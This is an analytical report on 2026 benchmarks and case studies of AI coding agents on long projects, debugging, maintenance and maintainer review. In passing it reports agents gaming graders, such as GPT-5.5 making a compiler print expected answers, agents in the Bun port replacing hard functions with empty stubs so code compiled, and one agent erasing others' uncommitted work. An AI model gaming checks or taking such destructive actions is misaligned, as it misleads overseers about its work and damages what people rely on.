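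The other projects include rewriting the server-management system Kubernetes in another language, writing a C compiler and building a spreadsheet program. Desai and colleagues estimate that a human expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each project. They gave the agents between two and ten hours, without telling them the limit. They tested 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each project, for a total of 1,300 attempts. Every combination, including those with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, failed more than 70% of its attempts.

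Attempts used a mean of 27.2 million tokens and a median of 7.6 million. Nearly all of these tokens were history that the harness resent to the model at each step. The model wrote about 150,000 tokens per attempt.

Most of the projects give no credit for partial success. In one attempt at the C compiler, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted code that passed 778 of the 780 visible test programs, and it scored zero. If an agent's compiler had a 99% chance of handling each of 780 programs correctly, independently of the others, it would pass all of them in about one attempt in 2,500. At 99.9%, it would pass all of them almost half the time. An agent could therefore improve from 90% to 99% per program without any visible change in its score. All-or-nothing grading hides progress near the bottom of the scale, unlike SWE-bench Verified, which hid it near the top.

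Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent took at least one step towards tricking the grader, and in 10.2% it submitted work that contained the trick. The safeguards caught all 132 of these submissions, so none earned credit, but these figures leave out any cheating that went undetected. GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. In one attempt at the compiler, GPT-5.5 worked for about 500 steps, gave up on some features of the C language and made its program print the expected answers instead. As with GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks, the failing grade doesn't show how far the model would have got without cheating.

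### Partial credit for unfinished work

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, avoid the floor by grading each task in parts. The benchmark has 46 tasks, which include software engineering, games and scientific computing, so it measures long computer work in general. Many tasks start from a complete but deliberately broken project that the agent has to diagnose and repair. Each part of a task gets a score r between 0 and 1 and a weight w, and the task score R is the weighted average:

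R = Σ(w × r) / Σw

For example, if four equally weighted parts score 1, 1, 0.6 and 0, R is 0.65. Li and colleagues count a task as passed if R is at least 0.95.

Seventeen models attempted each task once, with a limit of 90 minutes. Grok 4.5 passed the most tasks, at 28.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 at 15.2% each. The average was 6.4%. But 63% of all runs earned partial credit, and 90 runs scored between 0.75 and 0.95, compared with 50 that passed. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but scored 0.94 on one and about 0.9 on three others.

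The scores are low partly because the benchmark's creators repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on the tasks and adjusted them until they were difficult for that model. A benchmark made this way will start with low scores for models of similar ability, whether or not model ability is still rising.

### Rebuilding programs and adding features

The same generation of models scores anywhere from almost nothing to 70% on other long tests. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes two of them. In one, ProgramBench, the agent can run an existing program and must write its own version that behaves identically. The 200 programs range from a small tool that runs a command whenever a file changes to FFmpeg, which processes audio and video. In early tests, no model produced a version that passed every check. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the checks on 3% of the programs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did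 so on 2.5%. That difference is a single program, which is almost no evidence about the rate of progress.

DeepSWE has 113 tasks in which the agent adds a feature to a real project, such as a new way of selecting items from a list in a small programming language. Its creators wrote the tasks and tests instead of taking them from the projects' past changes. Solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those on SWE-bench Pro, but each project's design is already in place. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%.

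FrontierSWE began in April 2026 with 17 tasks in implementation, performance and research. Anthropic's scores of 62% to 70% on the second version of FrontierSWE are for newer models than any that Desai or Li tested. These scores don't measure planning specifically, but they show that agents can now score well on some tests that require hours of work.

### Why long projects fail

Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the records of failed attempts on ten of the 20 projects and name the main cause of each failure:

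| Main cause | Share of 526 failures |
|---|---|
| The submitted code didn't work | 41.6% |
| Time ran out | 31.4% |
| The agent cheated | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent tested its work inadequately | 4.0% |

No second model or person checked the labels. The ten projects also exclude the chat service and every other product built for users, where the agent has the most design decisions to make.

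The table has no separate row for poor planning. It is counted mainly under code that didn't work, a category that also includes simple programming errors. On three projects that account for 99 of those 219 failures, agents typically committed to a wrong structure and had no time to recover. This suggests that planning matters a great deal, but nobody has separated failures caused by a bad design from those where the agent implemented a good design poorly.

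Lost information about the project is even harder to count. GPT-5.5 could label an attempt as a case of lost context or forgotten requirements, but the published totals merge that label into broader groups. Some indirect evidence comes from Terminus 2, one of the harnesses, which summarised the history in 71 attempts. None of those attempts succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. The summaries may have omitted something important, but attempts that are going badly also tend to last longer and so need summarising.

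Agents also repeat themselves. In Terminus 2, 32% of tool requests exactly duplicated an earlier request in the same attempt, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Either the model lost track of earlier results or the harness made them hard to find. Li's tests used Terminus 2 for every model but one, and Li reports that 79% of failed runs ended when time ran out (518 of 660, although Li's other figures imply 732 failures). The harness may have caused some of that lost time.

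The 79% and the 31.4% in the table are compatible because the studies counted timeouts differently. Li and colleagues classified runs by how they ended. Desai and colleagues attributed a failure to the time limit only if no more informative cause fitted, and they also allowed more time. A higher limit would help some runs on Li's benchmark, but the average score when time ran out was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. At the same pace, a run that had earned 0.3 in 90 minutes would need five hours to finish.

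Inadequate testing comes last in the table, but GPT-5.5 found some weakness in the agent's own tests in 524 of the 526 failures. That number is less informative than it looks, because an agent that submits broken work has nearly always missed something. A clearer example is a project to extend an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), in which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote its own testing script, got 34,212 passes and no failures, and submitted its work. The official tests also included faulty programs that the interpreter should have rejected, which the agent's script had let through.

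### What newer models do better

Neither paper followed the causes of failure from one generation of models to the next. Li's results do allow a rough comparison within families of models, all in the same harness:

| Models | Tasks passed, of 46 | Tokens per task, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 → Grok 4.5 | 0 → 13 | 16.0 → 8.9 |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 1 → 7 | 10.9 → 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 → 7 | 4.2 → 4.3 |
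| Kimi K2.6 → Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 → 3 | 10.3 → 8.5 |
| GLM 5.1 → GLM 5.2 | 2 → 1 | 5.8 → 8.4 |

Agents seem to be wasting less effort, at least in the Grok and GPT families. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 passed many more tasks than their predecessors while using roughly half the tokens. Desai and colleagues also found that agents rarely retried a failed command unchanged (1.3% of the time in Terminus 2 and less than 0.5% elsewhere). Such retries were a typical fault of GPT-4 in METR's transcripts.

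Models may also be getting further before they give up. When Kimi K2.6 stopped on its own without passing, its average score was 0.11, compared with 0.51 for Kimi K2.7 Code. But Kimi K2.7 Code still stopped at 0.92 on one task, and GLM 5.2 stopped at 0.90 on another. On a third task, seven models stopped between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. Models that get further before stopping still need to check all their work, and there is little sign that they have become better at it.

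The tie between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is the only result in the table that resembles a stall. But with one attempt at each of 46 tasks, a model that passes seven could have a true success rate anywhere from about 8% to 28%, so the newer model could be considerably better or worse than the older one. Neither benchmark has a measure of planning itself that could show a trend.

### The port of Bun

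Some projects much larger than any on these benchmarks have succeeded. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents ported Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes in Bun. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, and the port took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner, who created Bun, was the only engineer in charge. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an early version of Claude Fable 5.

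He began by spending about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate typical pieces of Zig code. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide, and other agents listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. About 50 workflows (scripts that assign tasks to agents in a loop) organised the work, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others checked it for faults and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, so that the first agent's reasoning couldn't influence them.

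None of the code worked at first. Fixing one structural problem revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which agents then fixed in about 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* The number of failing test files fell from 972 on the first run of the full test suite to 23 two days later. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms.

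The agents needed human help. Within two minutes of starting the main translation, one agent had set aside unfinished changes in a folder it shared with others, a second had restored some, and a third had erased the uncommitted work. Sumner had Claude change the workflow to forbid the commands responsible. Later, he wanted every part of the program to compile, and agents got it to compile by replacing the difficult functions with empty ones. He added a rule for the reviewing agents, and the behaviour stopped within hours. In both cases, a person noticed that the project as a whole was going wrong while individual agents were carrying out their tasks as they had interpreted them.

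By July, users and developers had found 19 new faults, which the team has since fixed. One was a clear failure of coherence. An agent had set a temporary size limit and noted in a comment that a later phase would supply the right value, but that never happened. The limit was 31 times too low and large projects ran into it, yet more than a million individual checks had not caught the error.

Sumner's account comes from the company that sells the model, and the estimate that three engineers would have needed a year is his own. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the port works. He found a version of Bun newer than the latest official release in his copy of Claude Code, which is consistent with Sumner's statement that Anthropic was already shipping the port to customers. This doesn't show how much human work went into the port.

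### Why the old program mattered

The agents had much less to plan because they were rewriting an existing program. The new code kept the old structure file by file, so no agent had to decide what parts Bun should have or how they should fit together. An agent that was unsure what a function should do could read the original.

The old program's tests also helped the agents keep track of the project. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. Anthropic (2026), in its guide to such migrations, calls tests like these a "built-in referee". At each stage, a script could use the missing files, compiler errors or failing tests to identify the remaining work. No agent had to remember the state of the whole project or judge whether it was finished, which are two of the things agents get wrong on SWE-Marathon.

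Developers who lack suitable tests can use the old program to create some. Anthropic describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads one of its teams, ported a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. Claude wrote a script that ran both versions through seven realistic scenarios and compared the results. Then it designed a larger set of tests, and over four nights it ran them and fixed what failed. Krieger was changing the program's structure as well as its language, so he needed a new design. He ran the entire port three times, discarding the code and revising his instructions after each of the first two runs. The need for three full runs is a hint that planning a redesign is harder to hand over to AI than translation, though the evidence comes from only one project.

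But having an old program to port is not enough by itself. Agents often failed at one of SWE-Marathon's ports, even though the original was a Ruby web application with about 4,000 lines, less than 1% of Bun's size. Those agents worked for hours instead of days, with nobody to correct them. The Bun port used about 79 billion tokens, counting repeated input, which is nearly 3,000 times the average for a SWE-Marathon attempt. It was also graded more leniently. Under SWE-Marathon's grading, it would have scored zero if the hidden tests had covered just one of its 19 faults.

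The Bun port is therefore good evidence that agents can carry out a known plan on a very large scale with a person supervising, but much weaker evidence that they can make the plan. Someone who wants a new chat service has no earlier version for the agents to copy, and has to find other ways to tell whether the design is good.

### What a plateau in planning would look like

The published results on SWE-Marathon and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench come from models that companies have since replaced. To look for a plateau, evaluators would have to test several later generations of models from different companies on the same projects, with the same harness and enough time that doubling it would barely change the scores. For the results to show a stall, both the pass rate and partial scores would have to stay flat. If agents completed more of each project every year but still failed the last few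 checks, their pass rate could stay at 20% even though they were improving.

Even flat partial scores wouldn't show that planning was the obstacle. Evaluators could find out by giving half of the agents a design by a human expert. The results might look like this:

| Model release | Passed with the agent's own plan | Passed with an expert's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 30% |
| Second | 21% | 50% |
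| Third | 20% | 70% |

These invented figures would be strong evidence of a plateau in planning, because the agents keep getting better at carrying out a good plan but no better at producing one. If both columns stayed flat, the limit would be elsewhere. A similar test could isolate the effect of losing information. Halfway through a project, evaluators would give some agents an accurate record of every decision so far and all the remaining work. If the record helped the newest models as much as it had helped older ones, the newest models would still be weak at keeping track of a project.

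These experiments would need many attempts. On SWE-Marathon, each combination of model and harness made 100 attempts. At success rates of around 30%, two models would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before the gap was unlikely to be chance. The comparison is even less certain because the attempts repeat the same 20 projects. One attempt can cost hundreds of dollars, and a full round of testing costs tens of thousands.

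Desai and colleagues have published their tasks and the records of agents attempting them. Models trained on this material could score higher without becoming more capable, which could hide a plateau. A flat score would be more convincing evidence of a stall, because the models would have failed to improve even though they could have trained on the answers.

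## Experiments on debugging and maintenance

Once people use a program, most of the work is correcting and extending it, and any change can break something that used to work. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic estimate that maintenance makes up 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost.

Debugging alone takes several steps, and an agent can be good at one and poor at another. For the web shop whose checkout total is one cent too high, they are:

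1. Reproduce the fault: place the same order and get the same wrong total.
2. Form hypotheses: suspect the tax, the discount or the rounding.
3. Gather evidence: print the total after each stage of the calculation.
4. Find the cause: trace the extra cent to a changed rounding rule.
5. Repair it: restore the old rule.
6. Check for new faults: recalculate other orders.

Most coding benchmarks score only the result of the last two steps, so an agent that fails gets the same score whether it misunderstood the fault or repaired it incorrectly.

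### Finding the cause

Microsoft researchers built debug-gym in 2025 to study how agents gather evidence. It let an agent pause a running Python program and inspect its variables, as programmers do with a debugger. The models of that time are too old to support conclusions about today's agents.

ITBench-AA, from IBM and Artificial Analysis, tests whether an agent can find the cause of a fault in a running system, without asking for a repair. For each of 59 incidents, the agent gets a record of alerts, events, error traces and measurements. In one incident, seven alerts reported high error rates because someone had taken servers offline for maintenance, so an agent that looked only for a mistake in the code would have missed the cause.

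*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* gives an agent zero for an incident if it misses any root cause. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 46.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.8%, a difference of about half an incident. These scores come from a single round of tests, so they don't show whether performance is improving.

A correct diagnosis is also weaker evidence of skill than it seems. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), another benchmark of this kind, points out that two agents can give the same diagnosis with very different support for it. Suppose the checkout page fails because a database several services away has run out of memory. One agent follows the errors back to the database, while another guesses that memory is the problem because it often is. Both get full marks on a benchmark that checks only the diagnosis, so scores could rise because agents had learned which causes are common.

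Some evidence suggests that diagnosis was still improving in mid-2026. On Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the data company Snorkel AI (2026), Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks at the first attempt. This was a 40% relative improvement on Opus 4.8, which would put the older model at about 44%. Snorkel AI attributes the gain largely to tasks that require investigation. However, the score does not measure code quality, and the comparison covers only two models from one company.

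### Several bugs in the same code

Repairing one bug after another adds a difficulty, because each repair changes the code that the next one starts from. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, collected 100 chains of bugs from 54 Python projects, nearly all of them three bugs long. The bugs in a chain affect overlapping code. Seven models attempted each bug both from correct code and on top of their own earlier changes. GPT-5.5 fixed these shares:

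| Position in the chain | Starting from correct code | Starting from its own changes |
|---|---|---|
| First bug | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Second bug | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third bug | 75.9% | 28.2% |

When the code was correct, the later bugs were easier than the first, so the fall in the right-hand column must come from what the agent had left in the code. All seven models showed this pattern.

Some agents changed too much. In one chain, an agent rewrote three files unrelated to the bug, and a later repair failed all eight of its tests. But among the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single file, about nine times as many came from changing too little as from changing too much. In a chain from the medical imaging project MONAI, the original programmers fixed a bug by changing five files. The agent changed only the two named in the bug report, and a later test failed even though the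 agent had edited the right file correctly.

The MONAI agent may have done everything the report asked for, since the later test relied on some reorganisation that the original programmers did at the same time and that nobody had told the agent to do. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests contain requirements no one could infer from the earlier reports, and they think this explains a small share of the failures. They don't measure that share, and it could be larger than they think, because changing too little is by far the most common fault they traced.

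The results for whole chains also suggest that successful repairs did little damage. On average, agents fixed every bug in 20% of the chains when they started each repair from correct code, and in 17% when they built on their own changes. If repairs that passed their tests had often made the next bug harder to fix, the second figure would be much lower. Most of the harm probably came from bugs the agent had already failed to fix. In that case, ChainSWE mainly measures how failures spread, and is weaker evidence of whether working code from an agent is hard to maintain.

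### Working code that is hard to change

A change can pass every test and still cause trouble several changes later. Suppose a customer of the web shop orders two lamps at €50 each. In March, the agent adds discount codes in the simplest way, by overwriting the order's total. With a 20% code, the stored €100 becomes €80, the customer pays the right amount and the tests pass. Three more requests follow:

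1. The shop introduces gift cards. The agent subtracts a €30 card from the stored total, leaving €50 for the customer's bank card, and the tests pass.
2. The shop wants emailed receipts. The agent prints the €50 charged to the bank card, and the tests pass.
3. The shop wants automatic refunds. A customer who returns both lamps should get €50 back on the bank card and €30 back on the gift card, but the order record contains only the figure €50.

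The agent can work out from the price of the lamps that €50 came off the bill, but it can't tell how much of this was the discount. If it puts the whole €50 on the gift card, the customer gets €20 too much. It can start storing discounts separately, but this won't recover the missing figures for old orders, so a test that refunds an old order fails.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested for this kind of harm directly. They deleted the contents of some functions in real projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed all the tests of existing behaviour. An agent then tried to fix a bug or add a feature, starting once from the agent's version and once from the human original. Both versions worked, so a difference in success should reflect how easy each was to build on.

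Agents usually did worse when building on agent-written code than on human-written code, but the size of the effect varied a lot. On problems from SWE-bench Pro, the success rate of GLM 4.7 fell from 45.2% on human code to 32.0% on agent code, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 46.3% to 38.6%, while GPT-5 did about equally well on both. The average drop was 4 percentage points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring. In 454 cases, an agent succeeded on only one of the two versions. It was the human version in 64% of these cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

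Changes in how the first piece of code handled bad input and errors predicted which version would cause trouble, but the usual measures of its complexity and length didn't. For example, an agent's function might return an empty value where the human one reports an error, and later code that relies on the error goes wrong. This is only part of the explanation, because an AI grader could connect the failing test to such a change in only about a fifth of the cases it examined.

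Contamination could also explain some of the gap. If a model has memorized the fix that people later wrote for the human code, that fix would suit that code better than the agent's rewrite, so agent code would look harder to maintain than it is.

### Programs that agents extend again and again

A single follow-up change tests maintenance only briefly. *SlopCodeBench* has agents repeatedly extend their own programs, over 196 stages in 36 problems. It tracks erosion, the concentration of complexity in a few parts of the code, and verbosity, the amount of redundant code. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as the code in 473 human-written Python projects. The human projects also got worse over time, but less often and by less.

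Instructions to write good code initially reduced both problems by up to a third, but the code then deteriorated as fast as it did without them. Better prompts could therefore raise a benchmark's quality scores without making agents any better at preventing that deterioration.

Of these experiments, this benchmark's success rates come closest to showing a stall. The best agent in the original paper passed 29 stages (14.8%). On a Snorkel AI leaderboard that includes newer models, GPT-6 Astra passes 32 (16.3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 pass 28 each. But the same runs score about 70% on a more lenient measure of core functions, so the strict grading could be hiding progress, as with the C compiler in SWE-Marathon.

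The leaderboard also suggests that code decays less when an agent works at a higher effort setting. GPT-6 Astra had an erosion score of 0.56 at very high effort and 0.70 at medium effort, though the two runs used slightly different versions of the harness. Opus 5.5 scored 0.70 at medium effort. The very high effort run cost nearly three times as much per stage, so a company can apparently get somewhat tidier code by spending more.

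### Up to twenty rounds of changes

SWE-CI measures how well AI agents maintain code by how their edits affect test results. In each of its 100 tasks, the agents start with an old version of a Python project and work toward a newer one. The two versions are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. In every round, one agent, the architect, reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another, the programmer, edits the code to meet them. An external system then runs the tests, and the next round starts from the edited code. A task can last up to 20 rounds.

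After each round, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the distance the agents have covered:

a = (tests passing now − tests passing at the start) / (tests passing in the newer version − tests passing at the start)

If the old version passes 100 tests, the newer one passes 150 and the agents' version passes 120, a is 0.4. If the agents' version passes fewer than 100, the loss is divided by 100 instead, so breaking everything gives −1. The overall result, EvoScore, is a weighted average of a over the rounds:

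EvoScore = Σ(γ^i × a_i) / Σγ^i

EvoScore gives later rounds more weight when γ is above 1. If γ is 1, an agent that scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 over three rounds ties with one that scores 0.6 every time. If γ is 2, the improving agent gets 0.77 and the other still gets 0.6. The weighting is based on the idea that poorly structured code will slow an agent down in later rounds. But an agent may also score well in later rounds because it is good at hard bugs, so EvoScore doesn't measure maintenance alone.

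The share of tasks completed without a regression is easier to interpret. A regression is a test that passed before a change and fails after it. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. State of AI's *SWE-CI Benchmark*, a summary of the first version of the paper, gives 51% for Opus 4.5 and 76% for Opus 4.6.

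That is a large improvement for one release, and too large to be chance with 100 tasks. If every task took ten rounds, the risk of a regression per round would have fallen from about 6.5% to 2.7%. The actual drop in risk per round may be smaller, because better models finish in fewer rounds and so have fewer chances to break something. Newer models also always beat older ones from the same company on EvoScore, with the largest gains among models released in 2026.

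The levels are less informative than the trend, because the instructions forbid both agents to run any tests until the round is over. Human programmers would also break more code if they couldn't test their work, but nobody has measured how much more on these tasks.

SWE-CI gave agents up to 20 rounds to repair their work. Most of the gains came in the first four, and weaker models often used all 20 without finishing. Such diminishing returns are normal even if an agent's skill never changes. An agent that fixes half of the remaining faults in every round will have fixed 50% after one round, 75% after two, 88% after three and 94% after four. Agents also tend to fix the easy faults first. Evidence of a plateau would have to come from comparing generations of models and finding that new ones get no further than old ones in the same number of rounds.

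Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' successful changes with the human ones. Code from all 20 models scored worse than human code on a maintainability index, although 15 of the models followed surface conventions, such as line length, better than people did. The agents also changed fewer lines, and Chen and colleagues suspect that people used the extra lines to improve the code's structure. But the agents' edits may be short just because the instructions in SWE-CI are to make only the necessary changes. That could also explain why the result seems to contradict SlopCodeBench, where agents wrote too much.

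### New features and broken old ones

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, let agents run tests and gave them larger pieces of work. They divided the history of seven projects into 98 milestones, each of which adds a coherent set of functions. An agent gets a milestone once it has finished the ones it depends on, and it keeps working on its own code throughout. An average milestone has 17 tests that should begin to pass and more than 6,000 that should continue to. Two measures keep these apart:

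- recall = tests fixed / tests that needed fixing
- precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

An agent that fixes 12 of 17 tests and breaks 20 others has a recall of 71% and a precision of 39%. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 38%, whereas models scored over 80% when every milestone began from correct code. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93% to 21%.

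During a project, agents went on adding new functions at a nearly steady rate, but precision soon levelled off as old errors spread to later milestones. Deng and colleagues conclude that agents struggle with preventing regressions more than with writing new code. This levelling off happens within a single project. Whether the ability itself has stalled depends on how successive models compare:

| Models | Recall | Precision | Milestones fully completed |
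|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 28.5% → 47.6% | 18.9% → 29.6% | 5.5% → 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | 40.8% → 56.3% | 28.0% → 37.8% | 6.3% → 11.6% |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.8% → 49.7% | 20.9% → 27.8% | 8.2% → 9.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 32.7% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 21.6% | 13.4% → 11.0% |

Precision rose in three of the four pairs, but this doesn't necessarily mean that regressions fell by as much, because precision also rises when an agent fixes more tests and breaks just as many. For a typical milestone, the averages correspond to about 7 tests fixed and 20 broken for Opus 4.5, and about 10 fixed and 17 broken for Opus 4.6. On this estimate, fixes rose by nearly 40% while breakage fell by only about 15%. The estimate is crude, because milestones differ widely and one bad line can break thousands of tests at once.

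### Ability, training or test design

Some of these failures come from the design of the benchmarks. SWE-CI prevents agents from checking their work, ChainSWE sometimes checks for changes that nobody requested, and strict grading hides partial progress on SlopCodeBench. Fixing these problems would raise the scores, but probably not to the level seen on single bug fixes, since SWE-Milestone has a large gap even though it doesn't forbid agents from running tests.

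Training plausibly explains much of the rest. GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 specialised for coding, rarely ran tests and scored 13.5% on SWE-Milestone, while GPT-5.2 itself scored 23.3%. Its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, reached 28.9%, so the weakness was hardly permanent. Across models, the worst results came from agents that repeatedly edited the same files without testing. Training on isolated problems might produce such habits, because the model never has to work with its earlier code.

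Chen and colleagues also think training affects how rankings on SWE-CI shift with γ. In their results, GPT and DeepSeek models do relatively better when early rounds count more, and Kimi and GLM models do relatively better when later rounds count more. But State of AI reported the reverse from the paper's first version, so the pattern is too uncertain to show anything about how the companies train their models.

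It is unclear whether maintenance is improving as fast as the fixing of single bugs. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the score on SWE-bench Verified fell by about a point in the same harness, while the share of SWE-CI tasks without regressions rose by 25 points. That comparison makes progress on maintenance look relatively better than it is, because SWE-bench Verified had little room left for real gains. But from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 57.1% to 64.3%, while the share of bugs fixed on top of the agent's own changes went from 43.0% to 40.5% in ChainSWE's simplest setup. When the agent started from correct code, its score on the same bugs also barely changed (64.0% to 64.5%), so whatever limited Opus 4.7 wasn't specific to maintenance.

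Single-issue scores have since risen. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97%, though memorised answers may well inflate that figure. The SWE-CI, SWE-Milestone and ChainSWE results above are all for older models, so comparing rates of improvement would require testing Opus 5 and its successors on those benchmarks too.

### More fixes and as many regressions

If agents stopped improving at maintenance while they continued to improve at bug fixing, results from successive models might look like this:

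| Model release | Requested fixes made | Changes that break something |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 20% |
| Second | 65% | 20% |
| Third | 80% | 20% |

These figures are invented. A user would notice that the third model solves more problems, but its chance of making ten changes in a row without breaking anything would still be 11%, the same as the first model's. If the third model broke something in only 5% of its changes, that chance would be 60%. If the rate stays constant as agents get faster, an agent that makes ten times as many changes will also cause ten times as many regressions.

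In the actual results, only the step from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro resembles this pattern, with higher recall and lower precision. One pair of models is not enough to establish a stall, and Opus 4.6 caused fewer regressions than Opus 4.5 on SWE-CI, which is evidence against a general stall.

A better test would count separate mistakes instead of broken tests, so that one faulty line that breaks many tests counts only once. It would also let agents run the tests they can see, and include human programmers working on the same code as a comparison, since they cause regressions too. The chains would need to be longer than ChainSWE's, which contain at most five bugs. *SWE-Chain* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents upgrade a software package from release to release, building on their own earlier code.

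Repeating Patel and colleagues' experiment with each new generation of agents would help locate the cause. If agents got better at building on both human and agent code but the gap between the two stayed at eight points, they would still be writing code that is harder to extend than human code. If the gap closed but regressions stayed as frequent, the obstacle would more likely be the last step of debugging, checking what else a change has broken.

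## Studies of human reviewers and developers

A human reviewer can reject a code change for faults that no test checks, such as clumsy code, ignored conventions or a solution to the wrong problem. On most projects, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can comment on. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then decides whether to merge it into the main code. These decisions are one of the few sources of evidence that would show whether agents had stopped improving at avoiding such faults.

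### Patches that had passed the tests

In March 2026, METR published a study of how maintainers judge AI-written patches (sets of code changes) for problems from SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR used the other 31 for a separate check.

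The maintainers knew that some of the patches came from people, but not which ones. This blinding was imperfect because AI-written code has recognisable patterns, and a maintainer might remember a human patch that was already part of the project. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR included 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready, so part of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. METR then divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

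METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that pass automatic tests. The maintainers' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, and the maintainers' scores were a third to a half of the test scores.

The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it is based on 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score of the model with 34% anywhere from 43% to 63%. But an error in that rate would change every model's adjusted score by the same factor, so it couldn't make a rising series look flat.

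Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its patches passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its patches failed only on code quality where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on it than Anthropic's models.

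The step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 is a small example of a false stall. The acceptance rate stayed almost flat, but the recorded reasons for rejection showed that the patches were getting closer to being acceptable. All-or-nothing grading on long projects can hide progress in the same way.

METR gave the agents one attempt at each problem, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim to have found a fundamental limit.

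### Whether acceptance rises more slowly

The adjusted acceptance rate rose by 9.6 points a year less than the test scores did, with a standard error of 5.5, so the true difference could be from about −1 to 20 points. When METR included only the models that led the field when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Acceptance rose more slowly than the test scores in Sphinx and pytest, but faster in scikit-learn. METR calls these results weak evidence of slower improvement.

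METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons, using rough estimates of how long each fix takes a person:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon according to tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
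| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the last column would have looked like a decline, but the next model had the longest horizon of all. Neither change is strong evidence, because most SWE-bench problems take similar amounts of time and the curve has to extend well beyond those times. The difference in doubling times is so uncertain that METR's interval for it spans more than 13 years. The large gap in level between the two columns is much more certain.

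All five models are now more than a year old. FrontierCode, which also measures whether maintainers would accept a change, is the closest thing to a current series. The scores of Anthropic's models on it were still rising in November 2026, which is evidence against a plateau in writing code that maintainers would accept, though Anthropic ran the tests itself.

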